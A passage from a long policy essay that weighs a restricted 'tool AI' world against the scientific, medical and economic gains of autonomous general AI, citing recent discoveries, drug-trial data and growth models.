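| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents | A general model run as agents |
| HAWK | A team of Claude agents and one researcher | A general model run as agents |
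| CRISPR-like enzymes | About 950 Claude agents, with a disputed amount of guidance | A general model run as agents |
| Protein binders | Claude operating specialised models | Specialised systems, if experts operate them |
| Olympiad problems | AlphaProof and a geometry system | Specialised systems |
| Faster multiplication | AlphaEvolve | A general model inside a narrow, automatic search |

Specialised systems alone would not have made most of these discoveries. But few supporters of tool AI want to allow only specialised systems, and Aguirre would allow general models that only answer questions. Such models could have produced a good share of the mathematics, so the discoveries most likely to have been missed are the ones that came from agents.

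A team that used agents might have managed without them. The HAWK researcher could have asked a passive model for ideas, chosen some, run the experiments and reported the results back to the model. This would have taken longer than 60 hours, but perhaps no longer than a normal research project. The AES attack would have been harder to supervise this way. Claude wrote about a billion tokens (fragments of text), which would take someone reading 250 words a minute roughly 25 years of full-time work to read. A supervisor could read summaries instead, but would then be approving the direction of the research rather than each step.

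It is also hard to say when a model has stopped answering questions and become an agent. Scientific American describes a prompt that OpenAI used for one successful proof, which told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. The user still asks a question and gets an answer, as with any chatbot. If those agents can only write mathematics to one another, a regulator might sensibly treat the system as passive, but if they can also run programs and use the internet, it looks much more like the teams that Aguirre wants to restrict.

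### Keeping the models that exist

Supporters of a tool-AI world could accept all this and propose keeping general models at their present level. The models that proved these theorems would still be available, and mathematicians and engineers could spend years applying them to problems nobody has given them yet. OpenAI's October release came from a single pass through about 4,000 problems, at a modest price for each.

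It is hard to decide when to freeze AI development. In July 2026, Anthropic said that only a year earlier language models couldn't break the most basic ciphers. If governments had frozen AI at the level of early 2025, as Aguirre then preferred, they would probably have prevented every 2026 discovery in the table, and hardly anyone would have known what they were missing. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A freeze in December 2026 would also prevent discoveries, and the loss would be just as hard to estimate.

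Most of these discoveries, however, haven't yet made anyone healthier or richer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) points out that a better estimate of how many primes there are doesn't help anyone find the particular primes that protect a website. The HAWK result is more useful, since it exposed a weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. Delaying a theorem also usually does much less harm than delaying a medicine. Mathematicians would be sorry to get the Riemann proof in 2050 instead of 2026, but it would be the same proof.

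### Where a computer can check the answer

Proof checkers give supporters of tool AI another good argument. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof checker from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the work of checking proofs by hand. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, which is also true of the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines, more than anybody will ever read, yet independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checking programs. A very powerful system that only wrote proofs could therefore be quite safe to use.

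People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no for a broader class of spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a Lean proof about those spaces would have been valid but not new. Go Check Yourself went through the definitions to confirm that Claude's proof concerns the right kind of space. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October results four days after their release, nobody had yet done this for the 42% with complete Lean proofs.

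Mathematicians may also learn little from a checked proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that OpenAI's paper on his subject explains routine material at length and makes the interesting idea hard to find, and that he gained no understanding from the Lean version. People can solve this problem with some effort. Within days of the invariant subspace result, for example, the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a readable explanation of how it works.

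The larger limitation is that few subjects have anything like Lean. Cryptography has a partial equivalent. Anthropic could confirm the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack can't be run because it requires an impossible number of encrypted messages, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Biologists have no program that can determine what a new enzyme does in a living cell.

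Checking a model's proofs also does nothing to limit what else the model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including developing better AI. Williams considers this possible but uncertain, since a model that can prove the hardest theorems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Governments could guard against Yudkowsky's worry by allowing powerful AI in mathematics only if it is a specialised prover, but they would then rely on systems whose best-known achievement is probably still a silver medal in a mathematics contest for teenagers.

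## How much of the promised medical progress could such a world have?

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. People would be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's, and cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more. These gains are so large that it matters a great deal how much of them a tool-AI world would have to give up.

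Amodei admits he had no rigorous method for drawing up the list, and part of it looks optimistic even by his own figures. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. Still, half of what he predicts would be an enormous achievement.

Amodei has in mind an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, works by itself for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is not tool AI, because it has the combination of high autonomy, generality and capability that Aguirre wants to prevent. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, and he says that people who picture a tool for analysing data misunderstand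 him.

### What a million geniuses would have to wait for

Amodei doesn't expect even this AI to cure everything in a week. More intelligence doesn't help when something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and what would run short once intelligence is plentiful.

Time is the first limit on medical progress. Cells take time to grow, experiments on animals can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Scientists can run many experiments at once, but not when each depends on the result of the last. Good data are also scarce. Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that separate one cause from the thousands of other things going on in a cell. The body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to change one part of it predictably. Rules also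 limit what anyone may do to a patient. Some of them protect patients, though Amodei thinks others only add delay.

He thinks AI would gradually find ways round these limits, mainly by inventing better methods. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that gives the field a new tool, such as gene sequencing or CRISPR, and these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, they could happen ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people tend to make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that some could have come much sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

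The CRISPR example supports the case for general models better than the case for agents. A model that had read all of microbiology but only answered questions might have suggested the idea in 1995. Somebody would still have had to take the suggestion seriously, and Amodei says that promising work often waits years because other scientists won't support it. A million agents with their own laboratories could test such an idea without convincing sceptics, while scientists with a chatbot would still have to apply for a grant.

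### From a molecule to a medicine

Most of the hoped-for cures would be drugs, and developing one can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The table shows the usual stages. The durations and pass rates for human trials are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The figure for the first stage comes from *AI Meets IPF* (Springer Nature Communities), the drug company Insilico Medicine's account of its own work.

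| Stage | Time | Share that move on | Effect of narrow AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target in the body and design a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years on average | – | Much faster, by companies' own figures |
| Test the molecule's safety in cells and animals | About a year for one AI-designed drug | – | Probably small, since animals react no faster than before |
| Phase 1: check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% | More candidates seem to pass |
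| Phase 2: see whether it seems to work, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | No clear improvement |
| Phase 3: compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% | Too early to tell |
| Regulator's review | About 6 months for a recent priority case, after the FDA accepted the application | – | No clear effect |

Multiplied together, the three pass rates mean that only 6 or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The biggest early loss comes in phase 2, the first proper test of whether a drug helps patients. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail there because the target doesn't matter much in the disease. Neither AlphaFold nor programs that design molecules for an already chosen target solve this problem.

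### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

AI could improve drug development by speeding up discovery or by making candidates less likely to fail. Suppose that discovery takes 5 years, and trials and approval take 7. If AI cuts discovery time by 80%, to 1 year, the total falls from 12 years to 8. If AI instead doubles the success rate in trials, each drug still takes 12 years, but twice as many candidates become medicines.

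Suppose also that 100 candidates enter trials every year and 6 of them succeed. The next table shows how many new medicines would come from research that begins today.

| Change | After 12 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48 | 108 |
| Discovery 80% faster | 24 | 72 | 132 |
| Success rate doubled | 0 | 96 | 216 |
| Both | 48 | 144 | 264 |

Faster discovery gives patients more medicines for the first 16 years, after which fewer failures would give them more. A patient who is ill now should therefore prefer faster discovery, while a healthy child should prefer fewer failures. Companies could also use the time saved on discovery to produce more candidates, but they would need more patients and money to test them all.

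Trials are a bottleneck task, meaning that they limit the total gain because nobody can speed them up along with the other steps. If a superintelligence designed every molecule instantly but could not shorten the trials, the total time in this example would fall only to 7 years.

Current evidence supports faster discovery. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, says the company has taken 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a candidate ready for development. After that, he says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Compared with Springer Nature Communities' industry average, this saves between one year and just over three, which is useful but less than the four in the example. Insilico is also reporting on its own product. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical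 Development* repeats a claim that one Insilico candidate took about 18 months and cost about $150,000, but advises caution about both numbers.

Nobody has yet shown that AI doubles the success rate. Bilodeau reports that the few AI drugs to reach trials have done better than usual in phase 1, but that the advantage might not last. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so this suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate. But even if every candidate passed phase 1, the overall success rate would rise by only 43%. To double it, companies would need a phase 2 pass rate of about 66%, so they would have to get much better at picking targets.

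### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of whether AI can pick a drug target. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and no existing drug reverses it. Insilico used generative AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it.

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a phase 2a trial, which is a small, early phase 2 trial. They randomly assigned 71 patients to take one of three doses of the drug (18 patients each) or a placebo (17 patients) for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting what.

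The trial mainly tested the drug's safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients on the drug had at least one new medical problem during treatment, compared with 71% on the placebo. Serious problems that the researchers linked to treatment were rare and similarly common in every group, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea.

The lung results attracted more attention. The researchers measured how much air each patient could force out after a deep breath. Among patients taking the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, this volume rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 10.9 to 185.9. Among those taking the placebo, it fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres (the interval ran from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6).

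The difference between these two groups is about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −11 to 248, which just includes zero. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the improvement statistically significant compared with placebo, but these intervals don't show that. The result is encouraging for a target chosen by AI, and Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that rentosertib deserves a larger, longer trial.

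Insilico has begun such a trial, with a design that Clinical Research News calls "surprisingly traditional". It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 40, for 52 weeks each. The first patient took a dose in September 2026, at one of 47 centres in China. AIAIAI.FYI gives October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

So a trial that treats each patient for one year will take about three years. Much of the extra time is presumably spent finding 320 suitable people with an uncommon disease. Software that searched hospital records for them might save Insilico more time than a better program for designing molecules, and it wouldn't require superintelligence.

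### The drugs closest to approval

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

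Zasocitinib clearly works against plaque psoriasis. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026) gives the results of two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 adults. In the first trial, 71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 32% on an older pill and 11% on a placebo. The second had similar results.

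Takeda (2026), which is developing zasocitinib, also tested it against deucravacitinib, a newer rival that blocks the same protein. The trial had 606 participants in eight countries. Linda Stein Gold, its principal investigator, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026) that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

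It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. According to AIAIAI.FYI, even Nimbus's head of research would not call it the first AI-approved drug, because the company found the compound in 2020. The target wasn't new either, since deucravacitinib, which went on sale in 2022, also acts on it.

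Zasocitinib shows the value of specialised software, which helped chemists find a much better drug for a known target years before the general models of 2026 existed. But such software does little to shorten the wait between finding a drug and getting it approved. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified the compound.

Other candidates have further to go or have failed. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that patients would need only every six months. It is running two phase 3 trials of 786 people each and expects results around the end of 2028. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but Bilodeau reports that the drug got no further than an early trial. We can't estimate AI's success rate from a handful of drugs, but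 by the end of the decade there should be enough phase 3 results to start.

### Screening for breast cancer

AI can also improve medicine without discovering new drugs. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Normally, two radiologists read each breast scan. Half the women in the trial had their scans read this way. For the other half, radiologists read the scans with help from an AI, which rated each scan for risk so that one radiologist could read most of them and two could read the riskiest.

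In a trial that the medical news service ecancer describes, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A country short of radiologists could use the time saved to screen more women.

Cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant and may well be due to chance. Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have harmed anyone, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would have been better evidence that the AI was catching dangerous ones early. The trial gives good reason to think AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, but not yet that it saves lives.

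This is the arrangement that supporters of tool AI want. The system does one job, radiologists make the decisions, and researchers can test it on a hundred thousand people before anyone has to rely on it. But the system improves one service modestly, and medicine would need a great many such tools to make 50 years of progress.

### Could much stronger AI shorten the trials?

Some people think more intelligence would do little for medicine until governments fix the institutions around it. IFP, an American think tank that studies how to speed up scientific progress, argues that many useful datasets sit in government agencies and universities where nobody can train AI on them. It calls the FDA's approval process "needlessly onerous". It also says leading scientists spend almost half their time on grant paperwork and can wait up to 20 months for the money.

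Drugs that would save lives but earn little profit also lack funding. IFP cites a list of achievable technologies from Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, which includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together these technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year, but most likely none will be available within five years. A tool-AI world could fund these vaccines, open up the data and reform the FDA, while a world with superintelligence might do none of this. IFP is not arguing for a ban, and it complains that many AI safety proposals neglect the harm from stalled progress.

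Amodei agrees that trials involve too much bureaucracy, but he blames much of their slowness on the drugs themselves. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it is worth taking. A drug that worked extremely well would need a much smaller trial.

The statistics support him. By a common rule of thumb, the number of patients needed in each group is about

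16 × (*s* / *d*)<sup>2</sup>

where *d* is the average benefit researchers hope to detect and *s* is how much individual results typically vary around the average. In the rentosertib trial, *s* was about 200 millilitres. To detect a benefit of 50 millilitres, a trial would need about 256 patients in each group. For 100 millilitres it would need 64, and for 200 only 16. Each time the benefit doubles, the number of patients falls by three-quarters.

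A more effective drug still needs as large a safety trial as a less effective one. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing a single case. A smaller trial also saves little time when the disease progresses slowly, because researchers still have to wait to see whether patients get worse.

Amodei points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects very good drugs could get through the whole process in about a year. But people achieved the nine-month approval without powerful AI. IFP credits Operation Warp Speed, the American program that combined guaranteed demand, help from across the government and simpler regulation. A tool-AI world could run similar programs for other diseases if it was willing to pay, although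 it might not have many candidates that work as well as those vaccines.

More ambitiously, AI could replace some trials. Amodei suggests that it could develop better experiments on cells and animals, or even simulations, to predict what a drug does in people. A simulator that accurately predicted phase 2 results would let companies drop most of the drugs that would fail before giving them to anyone. In the long run, that would matter more than any further improvement in designing molecules.

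Such a simulator could be narrow AI, since it would only predict the effects of drugs, so a tool-AI world would be free to use it. To build it, biologists would need measurements that nobody has made, some perhaps with instruments that nobody has invented. Amodei's virtual biologists would help most with this work. Human scientists with good tools might build the simulator too, but probably later. Whoever built it, regulators would want to see it make correct predictions about many new drugs before they let it replace a trial, so the first few years of testing would go at today's speed.

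Amodei's forecast depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery. If trials and approval still take seven years, only one round fits in a decade, and nobody can use the results to design a better drug and test it within that time. Making ten times as many discoveries would then create a very long queue for trials. A tool-AI world that cut most trials to two years could complete five rounds in the same decade, and might do better for patients than a world that built superintelligence but didn't shorten trials.

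The tool-AI world would be at its greatest disadvantage with diseases that nobody understands, such as Alzheimer's, and with ageing. A trial of an anti-ageing drug could take decades unless scientists found an early measure, perhaps in the blood, that reliably showed whether people were ageing more slowly. Amodei, who thinks lifespans could double to about 150, guesses that such a measure may be the most important thing missing. To confirm that it was reliable, scientists would still have to wait to see how long people lived.

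## How much richer could such a world become?

Like medicine, other parts of the economy have bottlenecks, and economists disagree about how much these matter. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to more than 20. For comparison, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, shows that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for roughly 150 years, a rate at which incomes double every 35 years.

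Hardly any of these forecasts cover a world where people deliberately stay in charge of powerful AI. In most, AI either remains a modest help to workers or eventually does everything. To estimate incomes in a tool-AI world, we have to use both kinds.

### Tasks times savings

The simplest estimate of the gain multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affects a tenth of the work and makes that tenth 20% cheaper, the country can produce the same output with 2% fewer resources, so productivity rises by about 2%.

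Daron Acemoğlu, who later signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, applied this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used estimates that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. Together these imply that companies would use AI for about 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labour costs on the tasks where people used it. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving on those tasks was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, about as much as American incomes normally grow in four months.

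Later work gives reasons to doubt most of these inputs. The 23% came from a study of what computer vision cost at the time, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The 27% came from people using early AI assistants, which couldn't do a whole job by themselves. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoğlu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure.

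Acemoğlu also left out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the biggest problem with his paper and argues that wider use of AI in research could double productivity growth. AlphaFold's record so far suggests a smaller effect, though probably more than zero. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* puts several mainstream forecasts at around 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In its own most extreme scenario, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) is 32% higher by 2030.

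The rule works only for small changes, because it treats each task's share of the economy as fixed. When a task becomes very cheap, as computing has, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so making it even cheaper hardly matters. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that the computer on your desk has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but you aren't 100 million times more productive.

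### What people still have to do

Suppose an architect spends half the week drawing and the other half meeting clients and checking the drawings, and every building needs both in the same proportion. If software does the drawing instantly, the architect can spend the whole week on meetings and checking, and finish twice as many buildings. Further improvements in the drawing software will not raise that number.

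In general, if tasks are needed in fixed proportions and a share *s* of the work becomes free, output can rise at most

1 / (1 − *s*)

times. The limit is twofold if half the work becomes free, fivefold at 80% and a hundredfold at 99%. The last few tasks matter enormously, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit.

Any economy with tasks that machines can't do has such a limit, but a tool-AI world would deliberately reserve some tasks for people. If people had to keep making decisions that take up 5% of today's working time, output could rise at most twentyfold. That limit is high, but reaching it would require everyone to spend all their working time on those decisions. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people got better at making them.

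A government could raise the limit by requiring less supervision. If people spent 1% of today's working time on decisions instead of 5%, output could reach a hundred times today's level. In the antibiotic search, for example, people choose the tests in advance and don't review each of the 10,000 molecules. But companies would have a strong reason to extend this approach to decisions that people ought to review more closely.

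Real economies are more flexible than the architect's office. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. With fixed proportions, σ is zero. If σ is one or more, no task is essential, and output can grow without limit even if people never get better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes substitution possible but difficult.

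The gain also depends on whether the people whose work becomes free can move to the tasks that remain. If they can, and people did all the work to begin with, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup>

If nobody moves, the exponent is only σ/(1 − σ).

| Share of work that becomes free | Fixed proportions, people move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, people move |
|---|---|---|---|
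| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 2 times | 10 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7 times | 720 times |

To illustrate the effect of bottlenecks, Jones and Tonetti assume that nobody moves to other work. They find that if machines became infinitely productive at all the work now done by software, which makes up about 2% of GDP, GDP would rise by at most 2% when σ is no higher than 0.5. If machines became infinitely productive at all the thinking work that people could do remotely, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the gain would be less than 20% with σ at 0.3.

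These results are surprisingly small, but they describe an economy where millions of former office workers do no useful work. The table suggests that finding them other jobs would matter about as much as the technology. That would take years, and some might not want the jobs available, such as electrical work.

### When no bottleneck remains

The highest growth forecasts come from models in which AI can do every job. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world's output in under three years. They estimate about an even chance that widespread automation, followed by such growth, will happen this century.

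They argue that growth is limited today because a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers, and each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. If AI can replace workers, the country can build AI workers too. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers should then roughly double output, and the extra output can be used to double them again.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker might need about $15,000 of hardware, if software becomes as efficient as the brain. They start from a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations a year, and divide it by the 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> that a dollar's worth of AI hardware could do in a year. In their model, an economy that built such workers and reinvested about 20% of its output, a normal saving rate for a Western country, would grow by more than 30% a year.

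New ideas would make growth faster still. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

*Y* = *AK*<sup>β</sup>

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β describes how much output rises when the stock grows. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling the effort put into research eventually raises *A* by only about 25%, equivalent to an exponent of 0.32. Growth keeps accelerating if β and 0.32 add up to more than one. That requires β to be above 0.68, so doubling all the machines would have to raise output by at least 60%. Shortages of land or energy could push β below that, but it isn't obvious that they would.

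They consider nine objections, including shortages like these, a preference for things made by people, and regulation. They find many too vague to put a limit on growth. They take regulation more seriously but doubt it would hold, because it would probably need lasting global cooperation. In a tool-AI world the regulation does hold, so their even odds don't apply to it.

The same is true of *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research group Epoch AI that combines a forecast of computing power with models of automation and growth. In its default scenario, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The usual rate is about 3%. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social friction, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This omission makes the model a poor guide to a world that deliberately creates such friction.

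In the simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about 50 times OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. It also warns that people who keep adding bottlenecks to a model may only be forcing the result they want. That warning is reasonable, but investors who spend far less than the simulated optimum may know of bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

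### Slow explosions

Jones and Tonetti built a model that allows for both bottlenecks and explosive growth. Automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but the work still done by people limits output until machines can do nearly everything. They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Actual growth has already fallen short of this faster scenario, which begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual American rate.

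They also compared a future where machines eventually do every task with one where people permanently keep about 3% of tasks. In the slower version, the two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years and diverge only when machines have taken over nearly everything else. If that is right, reserving those tasks for people would cost very little at first and a great deal later.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the bottleneck argument's assumption that the economy consists of a fixed set of tasks, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. When something stays expensive, people can buy something else instead. Somebody who can't afford a human tutor might be happy with a very good AI one, and then human tutoring is no longer a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task, but they assume the economy will always need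 every task. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such constraints.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy where AI takes over all research on software but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years because better software speeds up research elsewhere, and the extra output funds still more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

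ControlAI's rule against AI systems improving one another would break the software part of this loop, but other loops might remain. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes some that could transform the economy in 5 to 20 years without superintelligence. Those loops start with an AI that can fully replace a human worker, which a tool-AI world would also restrict.

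### Research or ordinary jobs?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that AI will enrich the world mainly by automating work across the economy, rather than through the scientific discoveries that advocates of tool AI and the heads of AI companies tend to promise. It estimates that research and development (R&D) accounted for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, of which private research contributed 0.2 percentage points and public research about the same. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment.

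The United States also spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on R&D labour, so an AI that could do ordinary jobs would be worth much more than one that could only do research. Erdil and Barnett add that an AI able to take over research completely could probably do most other jobs too. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only 6 could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The most important of the 14 was following safety procedures when handling toxic materials.

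Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, but that automating research alone might not.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives reasons to expect AI research to be an exception. AI researchers earn a lot, so companies have more to gain by replacing them. Few rules prevent this, and in research, unlike in surgery, one brilliant success can make up for many failures. A commenter there points out that curing cancer would be worth far more to people than it would add to GDP. This is important for how we value research, but it doesn't make research a larger source of income.

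If Erdil and Barnett are right, a world that used AI only as a scientific instrument would miss most of the economic gains from AI. But a tool-AI world could also automate ordinary labour. Aguirre's test permits driverless cars and would presumably permit a robot that only picks fruit, since both act on their own within a narrow job. However, companies would have to develop and test many such systems, while a general agent could learn one job after another with little extra work. A narrow system for a job that employs 2 million people would easily pay for itself, but one for a job that employs 2,000 might not.

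Physical work would also take time to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy where AI takes over thinking work first because physical work needs far more computation. In its example, AI can do all the thinking work after about 11.5 years, but people keep a large part of the physical work for decades. The example assumes that computing power grows by only about 22% a year, so the real gap could be much shorter. Even so, restricting AI agents in offices would matter less while a shortage of workers such as builders and nurses limited the economy.

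### What programmers have produced

Programming is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier.

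They distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the developer, and autonomous agents finish a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three on a developer's output.

| What the researchers counted | Output with AI compared with output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
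| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for people to use) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. If the stages were needed in fixed proportions, a 30% rise in releases would mean that AI had eliminated about 23% of the human work per release.

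The figures also help explain why people disagree about Acemoğlu's inputs. If these developers worked the same hours as before, the labour per commit fell by 64%, but the labour per release fell by only 23%. Acemoğlu's 27% looks far too low when measured by commits and slightly high when measured by releases, which are closer to what customers pay for.

Even counts of new apps may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on three of the four large marketplaces they examined, but people didn't download or rate new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or customers needed longer to find them. They also had only indirect evidence of quality and couldn't see most of the software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger.

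Earlier studies found less benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. A trial in early 2025 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* adds that METR's later estimates couldn't reliably establish the current gain.

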